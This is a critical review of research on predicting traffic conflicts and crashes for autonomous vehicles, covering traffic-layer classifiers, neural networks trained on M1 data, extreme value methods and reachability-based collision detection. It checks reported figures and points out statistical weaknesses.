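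A simulation can match real traffic volumes and travel times but still get close encounters wrong. Katrakazas and colleagues compared a crash index, based on how often a vehicle would need to brake harder than it can, with values from NGSIM, a set of recorded American motorway traffic. The values were similar for most of the day, which is some reassurance, but the researchers had no recorded conflicts from the M62 itself. *A Case Study for Surrogate Safety Assessment Model in Predicting Real-Life Conflicts* compared results from the same two programs with video of a busy signal-controlled junction in Doha. The simulated conflicts resembled the filmed ones in many ways but overstated the risk, especially for pedestrians. A junction is too different from a motorway to assume the same error on the M62, but the study shows that simulated conflicts need checking where they are used. Katrakazas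 and colleagues also warn that the calibration needs attention.

The simulation contained no autonomous vehicles. Every driver followed the Wiedemann 99 car-following model, which imitates human motorists, so the classifiers learned to recognise traffic in which human-like drivers get too close to one another. The same conditions may not be dangerous for a self-driving car, which could keep a longer gap and react faster.

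### Collisions in Athens

The only real collisions in the study come from two avenues in Athens, Mesogeion and Kifissias. The records, from 2006 to 2011, contain 472 collisions and 917 non-collision cases, each with 5-minute averages of speed, volume and occupancy upstream and downstream. Katrakazas and colleagues trained one classifier on these records and used it in an invented scenario, in which a vehicle drives dangerously for 80 seconds of a 5-minute period while the number of vehicles in range varies at random.

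The records went back an hour before each accident, but the researchers used only the last five minutes because they wanted the shortest possible prediction horizon. However, a 5-minute average is complete only at the end of the five minutes, which in these cases is about when the accident happens. Most earlier studies used readings from 5 to 10 minutes before the collision, as the manuscript notes, because that leaves a road operator time to act. A rolling average could give an earlier warning, but it would use readings that cover only part of the period the classifier was trained on.

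The vehicle-level part of the model was not tested on the Athens collisions. The detectors recorded only averages, so the movements of individual cars in the seconds before those 472 accidents are unknown.

### Forty-eight seconds on the M1

The researchers collected real vehicle-level data by driving an instrumented car down the M1 from Loughborough to the Watford Gap services on 23 April 2017. The trip took 58 minutes, but they analysed only the 48 seconds from 11:05:37 to 11:06:25 because these had the largest number of hazardous vehicles (those with a TTC below 1.5 seconds).

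Picking the worst 48 seconds is reasonable for a demonstration, since there is little risk to predict on an empty road, but the results don't cover ordinary driving. It is also unclear how dangerous those seconds were. The researchers mention no collision or emergency manoeuvre on the trip. If they used the model's TTC formula, which ignores lanes, some of the vehicles counted as hazardous may have been cars that the ego vehicle was overtaking normally.

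They scored the same 48 seconds of M1 traffic from that morning twice, first assuming that it was collision-prone and then assuming that it was safe. They did this for each of four classifiers trained on the simulated M62 data, one for each averaging period from 30 seconds to 5 minutes. They used only the classifiers' test scores in the calculation and did not run the classifiers on the M1 traffic.

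| Traffic assumed to be | Hazardous vehicle present? | Effect of adding the traffic layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-prone | Yes | Up to 9% higher |
| Collision-prone | No | Up to 14% higher |
| Safe | Yes | Up to 8% lower |
| Safe | No | Slightly higher |

The headline figure comes from the top row. The biggest rise, 14%, came when no vehicle was hazardous. If a model is meant to tell dangerous moments from harmless ones, a rise at harmless moments is an error, and here it was larger than the largest rise at dangerous moments. The two maxima probably come from different moments with different numbers of vehicles in range, so they don't show that the model got worse overall at telling dangerous moments from harmless ones. The thesis abstract reports that the model "reinforced" the identification of vehicles posing an imminent threat by 9–14%. If these are the same two figures, the 14% figure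 describes moments with no such vehicle.

In the third row, a vehicle under the 1.5-second threshold was present and the traffic layer lowered the estimate. The M1 data are identical in the first and third rows, so the difference between a 9% gain and an 8% loss comes entirely from what the researchers assumed about the traffic. The "up to 10%" figure describes only one row, and estimating the overall effect would require knowing how often a vehicle meets each combination and how often the traffic label is right.

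Katrakazas and colleagues report only the gain in their abstract, but they acknowledge much of this in the paper. They call the higher estimate when there is no danger "a potential drawback", though they add that a planning module could treat it as a reason for extra caution. They also say that when traffic is labelled safe, the car should trust its own sensors over the traffic information, and that the model needs further calibration for those cases.

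### Working the sum

The 5-minute classifier had the largest effect. Its accuracy was 0.8006 and its recall 0.8285. In collision-prone traffic with a dangerous vehicle present, the traffic coefficient is the average of these two values, 0.8146. The model adds this coefficient to its flags and divides the sum by $3N$, where $N$ is the number of vehicles sensed.

The manuscript has no formula for the estimate without the traffic layer, which it uses for comparison. The researchers may have left the coefficient out and changed nothing else. If so, the traffic layer adds $0.8146/(3N)$. The table lists this increase for a scene with one dangerous vehicle, counting each flag once.

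| Vehicles sensed | Without traffic layer | With traffic layer | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 94% | 27 |
| 2 | 33% | 47% | 14 |
| 3 | 22% | 31% | 9 |
| 10 | 7% | 9% | 3 |

With three vehicles in range, the rise is 9 percentage points, which matches the reported maximum. If the figure arose this way, "up to 9%" mostly reflects how many other cars were near the instrumented car. With the same classifier and the same danger, the gain would have been 27 points for a hazardous vehicle on an otherwise empty road and 3 points in heavy traffic. Relative to the starting value, the rise is 41% in every row.

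Katrakazas and colleagues also say that the estimate passes their example warning threshold of 65% sooner with traffic information. On this reading, however, the traffic layer makes no difference, because both versions are over 65% with one vehicle in range and neither is with two or more.

This reading can't explain all the results. The traffic coefficient is never negative, so adding it can't lower an estimate, but the researchers report a fall of up to 8% when traffic is labelled safe. Perhaps the version without the traffic layer divides by $2N$, because it has two terms where the full model has three. The next table compares the two readings for three vehicles in range, using the 5-minute classifier.

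| | Reported | Divisor stays $3N$ | Divisor becomes $2N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-prone, one vehicle dangerous | Up to 9% higher | 9 points higher | 2 points lower |
| Collision-prone, none dangerous | Up to 14% higher | 2 points higher | 2 points higher |
| Safe, one vehicle dangerous | Up to 8% lower | 2 points higher | 9 points lower |

The first reading reproduces the headline figure and the second roughly reproduces the fall, but neither reproduces both or can produce the 14%. When no vehicle is flagged in collision-prone traffic, the coefficient is 1 minus the specificity, or 0.2087. Dividing that by 3 gives at most 7 points, with a single vehicle in range. The 14% would fit if the researchers had used the high coefficient, 0.8146, when no vehicle was dangerous, since this gives 13.6 points with two vehicles in range. This is a guess, but in the Athens scenario they entered the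 wrong coefficient for the same combination of collision-prone traffic and no dangerous vehicle.

On any of these readings, the calculation uses no collision outcomes. Its inputs are a few flags, a count of vehicles and two test scores from a simulation of a different motorway. The estimate at a given moment, and the gain from the traffic layer, would be the same whether a car marked as hazardous hit the ego vehicle a second later or pulled safely into another lane.

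### Four classifiers with almost the same effect

The 5-minute classifier beat the 1-minute and 3-minute classifiers only on recall. The other two were far better at correctly identifying safe traffic and had higher overall accuracy. These reported scores don't support the researchers' suggestion that the 5-minute classifier had the greatest influence because it was better at detecting both dangerous and safe traffic.

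| Averaging period | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Traffic coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.7756 | 0.7714 | 0.7771 | 0.774 |
| 1 minute | 0.9219 | 0.6886 | 0.9996 | 0.805 |
| 3 minutes | 0.9222 | 0.6891 | 0.9999 | 0.806 |
| 5 minutes | 0.8006 | 0.8285 | 0.7913 | 0.815 |

The coefficients are so close that, with three vehicles in range, each of the four classifiers would add about 9 points under the first reading above. The researchers report a rise of about 6% for the 30-second classifier, less than its coefficient suggests. The 6% could be a typical value rather than a maximum, but the conclusion doesn't make that clear.

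This table gives the 30-second classifier a specificity of 0.7771, as in the manuscript's text, instead of the 0.9171 in the manuscript's table. The text is almost certainly right. The false alarm rate in the same row of the manuscript's table is 0.2229, which is 1 minus 0.7771, and the accuracy of 0.7756 also follows from 0.7771 if one case in four is dangerous. A specificity of 0.9171 would have given an accuracy of 0.88. The Athens classifier's specificity is 0.9171, so someone probably copied it into the wrong row. The error doesn't affect the 9%, because specificity isn't part of the coefficient when a dangerous vehicle is present.

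That omission is a bigger problem than the slip. The 5-minute classifier raised a false alarm in 21% of safe cases, compared with 0.04% for the 1-minute classifier, yet the model gives the 5-minute classifier's alarms slightly more weight.

### How often the alarm would be right

The importance of false alarms depends on how rare danger is. Take the 5-minute classifier, with its recall of 0.8285 and false alarm rate of 0.2087, and apply it to 100,000 five-minute periods, a little under a year on one stretch of road. The precision is

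$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8285\,p}{0.8285\,p + 0.2087\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of periods that are dangerous.

| | One period in four dangerous | One in a thousand dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous periods | 25,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 20,713 | 83 |
| False alarms | 15,653 | 20,849 |
| Precision | 57% | 0.4% |

In the simulated data, somewhat more than half of the classifier's alarms are correct. On a road where one period in a thousand is dangerous, the classifier would raise about 250 false alarms for each correct one, and the traffic layer would be in its "collision-prone" state for about five hours a day.

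The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, because the true figure depends on the road and on what counts as danger. Conflicts as brief as those in the simulation might be more common than that on a busy motorway at rush hour. If danger means collisions, the rate is likely to be much lower. A segment with one collision a month has one dangerous period in about 8,600, and precision there would be 0.05%.

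The 1-minute classifier would do far better. If one case in a thousand is dangerous, its precision would be about 63%, because its false alarm rate in simulation is only 0.04%. If that rate rose to even 1% on real roads, precision would fall to about 6%. Some loss is likely, because simulated traffic has no faulty detectors, roadworks or sudden rain unless somebody adds them.

The 5-minute classifier is still informative. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by about four (0.8285 divided by 0.2087), and the absence of an alarm divides them by between four and five. If the road is dangerous one time in a thousand, an alarm should raise the estimate to about four in a thousand, so the model's figure of 81% is about two hundred times too high.

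### The case for adding traffic data

The best argument for the method is that road detectors can pick up trouble that the car's own sensors miss. A radar has a limited range, and a lorry in front can block most of the view. The detectors would still register slow, dense traffic beyond the lorry, and a car with that information could leave a longer gap before any individual vehicle did anything alarming. As Katrakazas and colleagues point out, human drivers already get this kind of help from electronic motorway signs that warn of queues.

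An early warning of this sort doesn't need to be right very often if the response to it causes little disruption. A fourfold rise in the odds of danger may well justify keeping a longer following distance for five hours a day. Braking hard, or asking a passenger to take the wheel, is more disruptive and needs a more reliable warning. Katrakazas and colleagues propose that road operators could send warnings that prompt the passenger to take control until it is safe. With 250 false alarms for each correct one, most passengers would soon ignore the warnings.

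They also propose the traffic layer as a fallback. If most of a car's sensors fail, or bad weather blinds them, the car would still receive the traffic label and could slow down in collision-prone conditions until it reached a safe place or the fault cleared. But a car that has lost most of its sensors ought to slow down and stop even in safe traffic, so the label would affect how urgently it did so and perhaps where. The researchers didn't test a sensor failure in simulation or on the road.

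The method also depends on detectors, which the researchers acknowledge are mostly found on motorways. Data from connected cars could extend coverage to roads without them. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* (2025) rates the risk of road sections from collision warnings produced by cars' driver-assistance systems, with near-crash events as the measure of risk. The aim is to send drivers live updates through navigation apps. However, the share of warnings that prove right would still depend on how rare danger is on each section.

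## Later tests of adding traffic data to conflict prediction

The 2019 test couldn't show whether traffic data helps a car pick out dangerous vehicles, because the researchers decided in advance which vehicles were dangerous. Nicolette Formosa, one of Quddus's doctoral students at Loughborough, worked on a test that came closer to showing this. The team recorded real driving on the M1, used video to find conflicts, and trained neural networks to predict them from different sets of inputs, only some of which included readings from the road detectors. The researchers scored each network on the conflicts it caught and the false alarms it raised.

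### Fifteen trips on the M1

In *A New Modelling Approach for Predicting Vehicle-based Safety Threats*, Formosa, Quddus and colleagues describe 15 trips by several drivers between junctions 17 and 23. The car carried a radar, a camera, satellite positioning and a small weather station. It recorded about 910,000 readings at 15 per second, of which 59,657 (6.6%) counted as conflicts.

To label the conflicts, the researchers ran the video through an image-recognition network that found and tracked the surrounding vehicles. They looked for evasive action combined with closeness in time or space, and checked the results by hand. They wanted labels that didn't depend on the model's inputs, but only partly achieved this because the labels and inputs describe the same things, such as distance, speed and braking, even though the labels came from the camera and most of the inputs from the radar.

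At 15 readings a second, the 59,657 conflict readings amount to 66 minutes out of about 17 hours of driving. That is too much time for every conflict to have been an emergency, so "conflict" here covers a good deal of ordinary close driving. The paper reports no collisions, and people drove the car on every trip, so the data don't directly show how an autonomous vehicle would fare.

### Twelve sets of inputs

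The inputs fell into four groups: the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn; traffic data from detectors in the road, including flow, density and the variation in speed between lanes; six surrogate safety measures, among them TTC and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash; and the weather.

The researchers also computed the surrogate measures in two ways. The traditional way considers movement along a single line. The other uses "looming" to determine whether another vehicle is on course to hit any part of the ego vehicle. It tracks the angle that the other vehicle takes up as seen from the ego vehicle's front corners, the direction to that vehicle, and how fast the ego vehicle is turning. If the angle isn't growing, there is no threat. Otherwise, the other two quantities show whether the vehicle will hit the ego vehicle or pass by. Of the 18 combinations of rising, falling and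 steady values, the researchers treat four as conflict courses. This partly fixes the weakness in the 2019 formula, which could flag a car in the next lane during routine overtaking.

Adding looming improved every model that used surrogate measures. When TTC was the only surrogate measure, it raised recall from 28.9% to 33.1% and cut the false alarm rate, the share of safe readings that set off an alarm, from 9.6% to 6.4%.

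For each set of inputs, the researchers tried 360 versions of the network. They weighted mistakes on conflicts more heavily because there were roughly 14 safe readings for each conflict. The next table gives the main results on the test data, with looming wherever it applies. "Area" is the area under the curve of recall against the false alarm rate. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, however common conflicts are. The precision column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that 6.6% of test readings were conflicts.

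| Inputs | Area | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own motion | 0.623 | 75.8% | 44.9% | 11% |
| Traffic data | 0.734 | 79.2% | 22.9% | 20% |
| TTC only | 0.648 | 33.1% | 6.4% | 27% |
| All six surrogate measures | 0.792 | 54.7% | 6.9% | 36% |
| Everything, including weather | 0.941 | 86.8% | 10.6% | 36% |

The table leaves out overall accuracy. A model that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of 93.4%, higher than any of the twelve networks. Some of the published accuracy figures also can't be right. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, so the traffic-only network's accuracy must lie between its specificity of 77.1% and its recall of 79.2%, but the published figure is 75.8%.

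Formosa and colleagues report that using all the inputs improves on TTC alone by about 45%, which is the relative rise in the area under the curve from 0.648 to 0.941. TTC alone is a weak baseline, so the comparison with all six surrogate measures is more informative. The full network detects 32 more of every 100 conflicts than those six measures do, and its alarms are correct about as often.

Formosa (2022), in *Developing vehicle-based traffic conflict prediction algorithms using deep learning*, reports a 64.5% difference in recall over TTC alone, at a false alarm rate of 10%. The two networks without looming scored 28.9% and 81.6%, a gap of about 53 percentage points. Dividing that gap by the larger score gives almost exactly 64.5%.

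Even the best network, with a false alarm rate of 10.6%, would give about six minutes of false alarms in each hour of driving, compared with three and a half minutes of correct alarms. Formosa and colleagues consider this rate acceptable to industry. Like the M62 classifier, the network might be accurate enough for lengthening the following distance but not for an audible warning.

The output can't be used directly as a probability. If the weights were exactly 14 to 1, the network would behave as though half of all readings were conflicts, and the best network's alarm threshold of 0.389 would correspond to a real probability of about 4%. This is easy to correct, but a planning module that treated 0.389 as the real probability would brake far too often.

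### How much of the gain came from traffic data

The full network adds traffic data, the car's own motion and the weather to the six surrogate measures. The researchers didn't train a network on everything except the traffic data, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from that data.

The traffic data seems to have contributed a fair amount. The traffic-only network had no data on individual vehicles, but its area under the curve was 0.734, about the same as the 0.736 for the six surrogate measures without looming. In real traffic, the odds of a conflict were about 3.5 times higher when the network raised an alarm, close to the factor of four for the 5-minute classifier in the M62 simulation. When the researchers ranked the 20 inputs they kept, variation in speed came fourth, ahead of the car's own speed, and the weather inputs came last.

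However, the way they divided the data could have inflated the full network's results. They randomly assigned 70% of the readings to training and 30% to testing. Neighbouring readings are a fifteenth of a second apart and nearly identical, and 91% of the test readings would have had at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A network can then do well by matching test readings to nearly identical ones from training.

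Traffic and weather data make memorising easier because they change slowly. A particular combination of flow, temperature and wind direction can identify one stretch of one trip, and the network may learn only that there was a conflict on that stretch. The training and test scores were almost the same (0.947 and 0.941), but this doesn't rule out memorising here, because memorising would produce the same result. Training on twelve of the trips and testing on the other three would have shown whether the network was memorising.

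The network also predicts only 0.2 seconds ahead, or three radar readings. At 30 metres per second the car covers six metres in that time, and hard braking would slow it by less than two metres per second. Formosa and colleagues give the average human reaction time as 0.8 seconds, so a warning would come too late for a driver, but they intend the network for automated vehicles. Their definition of a conflict includes an evasive action, and the driver may already have lifted off the accelerator 0.2 seconds before the conflict. The car's acceleration is one of the inputs, so the network could partly be detecting the driver's response. This can't explain much of the result, because the network that had only the car's own motion did badly.

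The networks classify the present moment and do not forecast how one driver will respond to another, so none of them is interaction-aware in the sense used so far.

Formosa also tested the method in simulation, using a detailed simulator of the car and another of the surrounding traffic. Without any training on simulated data, it caught about 80% of rear-end conflicts and 73% of lane-change conflicts at a 10% false alarm rate. The simulation is a better test than the random split because the network can't have memorised these scenes. Recall was only a little lower than on the road, which suggests that memorising doesn't account for most of the earlier score. But simulated drivers and conflicts follow programmed rules, and the traffic simulator used data from the real road.

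### The follow-up at Imperial College London

After Quddus moved to Imperial College London in 2021, Cai, Camarcat and colleagues followed up the work there in *A stacked ensemble model for traffic conflict prediction in different road environments* (2024), which used three datasets. Drones filmed urban junctions and motorway segments in China, and instrumented cars recorded 19 hours on fast roads in China and the UK. People looked for braking, accelerating or swerving to avoid a collision, and found 193 conflicts in the recordings from the cars, about one every six minutes.

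In the stacked model, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network each make a prediction, and a fourth model combines the three. On the car data, it reached a recall of 99% and a specificity of 98.6%. On the drone data, both figures were between 86% and 90%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the car data were easier partly because they came from only five drivers.

These scores come from balanced data, with one randomly chosen safe case for each conflict, but conflicts made up less than 0.1% of all the observations. At that rate, about 7% of the alarms from a model with the car data's scores would be correct. A randomly chosen safe moment on a motorway is also likely to have no other vehicles close by, which makes it much easier to tell apart from a swerve than a tight but uneventful merge is.

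The test set was also small. With 193 conflicts and a fifth of the cases held back for testing, it would contain about 39 conflicts, and missing one would lower recall to 97.4%. A recall of 99% is possible only if the researchers counted individual readings or averaged several tests. The reported accuracy for the car data is 99.3% in the results and 98% in the conclusion. The 99.3% figure is higher than both the recall and the specificity, which is again impossible.

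Cai and colleagues don't compare versions with and without road-detector data. Speed variance is among the five most useful inputs for the car data, and it was also near the top of Formosa's ranking. However, Cai and colleagues don't define it, and the inputs they do list describe pairs of vehicles.

### From conflicts to crashes

All of these models predict conflicts. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with events rarer than any in the data, offers a way to estimate crash risk from conflicts. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

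The version that concerns thresholds is called the threshold excess or peak-over-threshold method. Choose a TTC threshold $u$, say 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters that go below it. For each one, record the excess $y$, meaning how far below the threshold it went. An encounter with a minimum TTC of 1.1 seconds has an excess of 0.4. The theory says that if the threshold is extreme enough, the excesses will approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, almost regardless of what the rest of the data look like:

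$$P(\text{excess} > y \mid \text{threshold passed}) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi\, y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets how large the excesses typically are, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly larger excesses become rarer. A crash is an encounter in which the TTC reaches zero, so its excess is the full 1.5 seconds. Multiplying the formula's value at $y = 1.5$ by the number of encounters that passed the threshold gives an expected number of crashes, even if the data contain none. The method could also use a measure other than time, such as the spacing between vehicles.

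The answer depends heavily on the shape. The table uses invented values, with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.3 seconds.

| Shape $\xi$ | Chance that an encounter past the threshold is a crash | Crashes per 10,000 such encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 173 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 67 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the last value, the curve ends exactly at a TTC of zero, and the model implies that crashes never happen. The standard error of $\xi$ is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of encounters. For the 193 conflicts in Cai's recordings from cars, that is 0.07, so the data could not reliably distinguish one row from the next. The formula can estimate crashes from data that contain none, but the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of seven.

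### Choosing the threshold

A looser threshold for what counts as extreme brings in more data, but some of it is ordinary driving that doesn't follow the curve. If the threshold is too strict, there are too few encounters to fit the curve at all. When the curve does fit, moving the threshold shouldn't change the estimate. In the third row of the table, 16% of encounters that go below 1.5 seconds also go below one second, and 0.6% of those are crashes, so crashes again make up 0.1% of the encounters below 1.5 seconds. Analysts therefore often plot the estimates for many thresholds and look for a range where they stay steady, which leaves room for judgement.

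*Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025) removes some of that judgement by estimating the threshold within the model. The model uses one distribution for the general conflicts and a generalised Pareto for the extreme ones, and fitting it determines the threshold between them. Its crash estimates were better than those from thresholds chosen with a plot or with quantile regression, which sets the threshold so that a fixed share of conflicts lies beyond it under given traffic conditions.

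### What the hierarchy and the traffic data add

A single site rarely has enough extreme conflicts, so researchers combine data from several. In a hierarchical model, each site has its own parameters, but these are assumed to come from a common distribution, which is estimated at the same time. This is a compromise between fitting one curve to the pooled data, which ignores real differences between sites, and fitting each site separately, which gives erratic estimates where data are scarce.

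If the true shape varies between sites with a standard deviation of 0.1, the hierarchical estimate for a site with 1,000 extreme conflicts would give about 91% of the weight to that site's own data and 9% to the average of all sites. With 100 conflicts the weights would be about equal, and with 10 the average would get about 91%. *Incorporating Heterogeneity Through Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, a dissertation chapter, fits and compares pooled and hierarchical versions of the threshold method, allowing for differences between vehicles as well as sites.

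Traffic data enter as covariates, meaning that the parameters of the curve change with the state of the traffic. For example, the scale could be

$$\sigma = e^{\,a + b \times \text{traffic volume}}$$

where the fit determines $a$ and $b$. If traffic volume makes no difference, $b$ comes out close to zero. This is a clear advance on the 2019 formula, in which the weight of the traffic layer came from a classifier's test scores and could even have the wrong sign. Small changes in scale have large effects. With a shape of −0.1, raising $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds makes a crash about nine times as likely.

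*Bayesian hierarchical modeling traffic conflict extremes for crash estimation* takes this approach to rear-end crashes at four junctions with traffic lights. It measures conflicts by a version of TTC that allows for acceleration. The covariates describe each cycle of the lights and include traffic volume and the size and speed of the shock wave, which is the edge of the queue that travels back up the road as cars stop. Both the threshold and the curve vary with the traffic, which matters because a threshold that is extreme on an empty road may be routine in a queue.

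Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) use the other main version of extreme value theory, which takes the worst event in each block of time instead of every event past a threshold. They combine data from 28 sites in Miami and calculate TTC in two dimensions, so it covers a car heading for a barrier as well as one heading for another car.

Fitting models like these means finding all the combinations of parameters that are plausible given the data. No formula gives these combinations, so researchers use a computer to draw a large sample of them. A widely used method, the No-U-Turn Sampler, treats the parameters as the position of a puck on a landscape where more plausible values are lower down. It pushes the puck and records where it ends up. The sampler stops each slide when the path begins to double back, so that the puck travels far enough to explore the landscape without returning to where it started.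 The spread of the sample shows how uncertain the crash estimate is. Fitting can be slow, but a car or a road operator can do it in advance, and putting new traffic readings into the fitted model takes almost no time.

The main weakness of this approach is its assumption that a crash is just a more extreme conflict. An alert driver who cuts in with half a second to spare behaves differently from a driver who is looking at a phone. If distracted drivers cause most crashes, a curve fitted to the conflicts of alert drivers will not predict those crashes, however well it fits the conflicts. Traffic covariates can improve that fit without improving the crash estimates, so the estimates need to be compared with crash records from the same sites, with and without the traffic data.

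## Highway collision detection with reachable sets and a learned driver model

The models described so far estimate danger from patterns in past traffic. Reachability methods instead start from what a vehicle is physically able to do and check whether any of it could end in a collision. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Engineering*, 2024; preprint 2023) combines this approach with a neural network that forecasts the other driver's acceleration. The method considers the ego vehicle and one other vehicle at a time. If the ego vehicle could escape whatever the other driver did, within stated limits, the method treats the pair as safe. Otherwise it calculates a collision probability.

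### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position a vehicle could reach within a given time, along with the speeds it could have there. Computing a forward reachable set means applying every allowed acceleration to the vehicle's present state. Wang and colleagues allow between −5 and 3 metres per second squared along the road and up to 1.5 to either side. Under these limits, a car could be anywhere in an area about 16 metres long and 6 metres wide after two seconds. The length grows with the square of the time, so after four seconds it is 64 metres.

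Two cars can't collide if their forward sets never overlap. On a busy motorway the sets overlap within a couple of seconds, because a car in the next lane has time to move across. A check that used only forward sets would therefore flag a lot of ordinary driving as dangerous. It would also leave out the ego vehicle's ability to react.

A backward reachable set includes that reaction. Imagine that the other driver is trying to cause a crash and the ego vehicle is trying to avoid one. The backward set contains every situation in which the other driver can force a collision:

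$$\text{unsafe set} = \{\, x : \exists\, u_s \;\; \forall\, u_e, \;\; \text{the cars collide within the time horizon} \,\}$$

Here $x$ is the relative state of the two cars, $u_s$ is the other driver's behaviour and $u_e$ is the ego vehicle's. The name comes from the calculation, which starts at the collision and works back in time. The calculation gives each state a value, roughly the smallest gap the ego vehicle can guarantee if both sides act optimally. The unsafe set contains every state where this value is zero or less.

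Finding the values means solving a partial differential equation over a five-dimensional grid of possible states: the distance along the road, the distance across it, the difference in heading and the two speeds. An earlier team needed about 70 hours to solve a seven-dimensional version. But a computer can solve the equation once, in advance, and the car then looks up the answer in a few milliseconds. In an example with the ego vehicle at 30 metres per second and the other car at 28, the backward unsafe area lay entirely inside the forward one.

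### What the guarantee covers

When a pair of vehicles is outside the unsafe set, the ego vehicle is guaranteed to have a way to avoid a collision, but it still has to take it. In one simulated crash, the check classified the two cars as safe at the start, but they collided about five seconds into the simulation because the ego vehicle did nothing to avoid it. This is consistent with the guarantee, but it means the method's collision probability of zero for such pairs is correct only if the ego vehicle responds well.

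The worst case assumes that the other driver brakes at no more than 5 metres per second squared. This leaves out an emergency stop, since a car on a dry road can brake at 8 or more. The same limits apply to the ego vehicle, which could also brake harder in reality, so the model can either underestimate or overestimate the danger. The grid covers only speeds from 20 to 40 metres per second (72 to 144 kilometres per hour), which excludes slow or stopped traffic at the back of a queue.

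Whether a situation counts as safe also depends on the time horizon. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, 15 metres behind a car travelling at 25. The car in front brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the ego vehicle immediately does the same. The gap keeps closing at 5 metres per second, so the cars collide after three seconds. Unless the ego vehicle can swerve, this situation is safe over a two-second horizon and unsafe over a four-second one. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) points out that such guarantees hold only for a finite time, and suggests lengthening the horizon until the unsafe set stops growing. Wang and colleagues don't state the horizon they used.

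The guarantee also covers only one other vehicle. The ego vehicle might be able to avoid the car in front by swerving and the car alongside by braking, yet have no single manoeuvre that avoids both. The look-up table is coarse, with headings 9 degrees apart. A car drifting sideways at one metre per second on a motorway is only about 2 degrees off straight, so the method has to interpolate between two grid points for nearly every ordinary lane change.

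### Forecasting the other driver's acceleration

When the other car is inside the unsafe set, the method computes a stochastic forward reachable set, which assigns a probability to every reachable state. The probabilities come from two long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, neural networks that process a sequence step by step and retain information from earlier steps.

One network estimates the chances that the driver will stay in the lane, move left or move right. It uses the positions of the driver's car and the surrounding vehicles over the last two seconds, whether there is room to move to each side, and how far the car is from the centre of its lane. The other network uses the same positions and the car's own past accelerations. For each of the three manoeuvres and each future time step, it predicts a normal distribution over the car's acceleration along and across the road.

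The forecast is interaction-aware in that it takes the neighbours' past positions as input. Wang and colleagues don't specify which neighbours they include, and they refer readers to earlier papers for the details of the networks. The forecast doesn't depend on the ego vehicle's plan, so it would be the same whether the ego vehicle was about to brake or speed up.

The method then divides the road into cells two metres long and one metre wide, and divides speeds in a similar way, which gives about half a million states. It starts with all the probability on the car's present state and uses the forecast accelerations to spread it forward in five steps of 0.4 seconds. At each step $k$ it adds up the probability $p_i(k)$ of every state $i$ that would overlap the ego vehicle's planned position, $\mathcal{H}(k)$, and combines the steps:

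$$P_{\text{col}} = 1 - \prod_{k}\Bigl(1 - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}(k)} p_i(k)\Bigr)$$

This formula treats the steps as independent, so it can count the same path several times and overstate the probability. Weiss and Behl measured the error this assumption causes.

### Updating confidence in the forecast

A forecast can be wrong, especially when a driver does something unusual. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) proposed that a robot moving among people should keep re-estimating how much to trust its model of them. Wang and colleagues adapted the idea by multiplying the standard deviations of the forecast acceleration by a factor $\beta$. A small $\beta$ concentrates the forecast around its mean, and a very large one makes all accelerations about equally likely.

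The method considers five values of $\beta$ at once and holds a belief $b(\beta)$ in each, starting at 20%. After each observation it applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(\text{observed accelerations} \mid \beta)\; b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(\text{observed accelerations} \mid \beta')\; b(\beta')}$$

The next table works through one update from the starting beliefs, simplified to a single observation.

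| | β = 1/3 | β = 1/2 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver does exactly what was forecast | 63% | 28% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Driver is three standard deviations off | 0% | 0% | 7% | 51% | 42% |

The final forecast is an average of the five forecasts, weighted by belief, so it widens sharply after the surprise. In the published formula, each update uses the last few observations (two in the suggested setting). With two, the previous belief already includes the older observation, so every observation counts twice and the beliefs settle faster than they should.

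### Results on German motorways

The driving data come from highD, recordings made from above German motorways. Wang and colleagues trained the networks on 135,531 samples and tested them on 19,482, with equal numbers of cars keeping their lane, moving left and moving right. On a motorway most cars are keeping their lane at any given moment, so a network trained on this mix may predict lane changes too often.

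The baselines were three other LSTM models, and the four together allow a comparison of two design choices. The table gives each model's root mean square error in position, not acceleration, over two seconds.

| | Forecasts position directly | Forecasts acceleration, then works out position |
|---|---|---|
| One network for manoeuvre and motion | 0.60 m | 0.44 m |
| Separate networks | 0.49 m | 0.22 m |

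Each of the two choices helps, and together they cut the error at three seconds to 0.47 metres, against 0.79 for the best baseline. But one baseline, the single network that forecasts acceleration, was plainly faulty, since it scored zero at recognising cars that were keeping their lane.

All four models use the surrounding vehicles as inputs, so without a non-interactive baseline the comparison doesn't show how much those inputs help. The new model's average error at two seconds was 0.34 metres. For a car accelerating at 0.2 metres per second squared, a constant-speed forecast would be off by only 0.4 metres at that point, so the model's gain over simple physics in ordinary driving might be fairly small.

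### What the confidence update added

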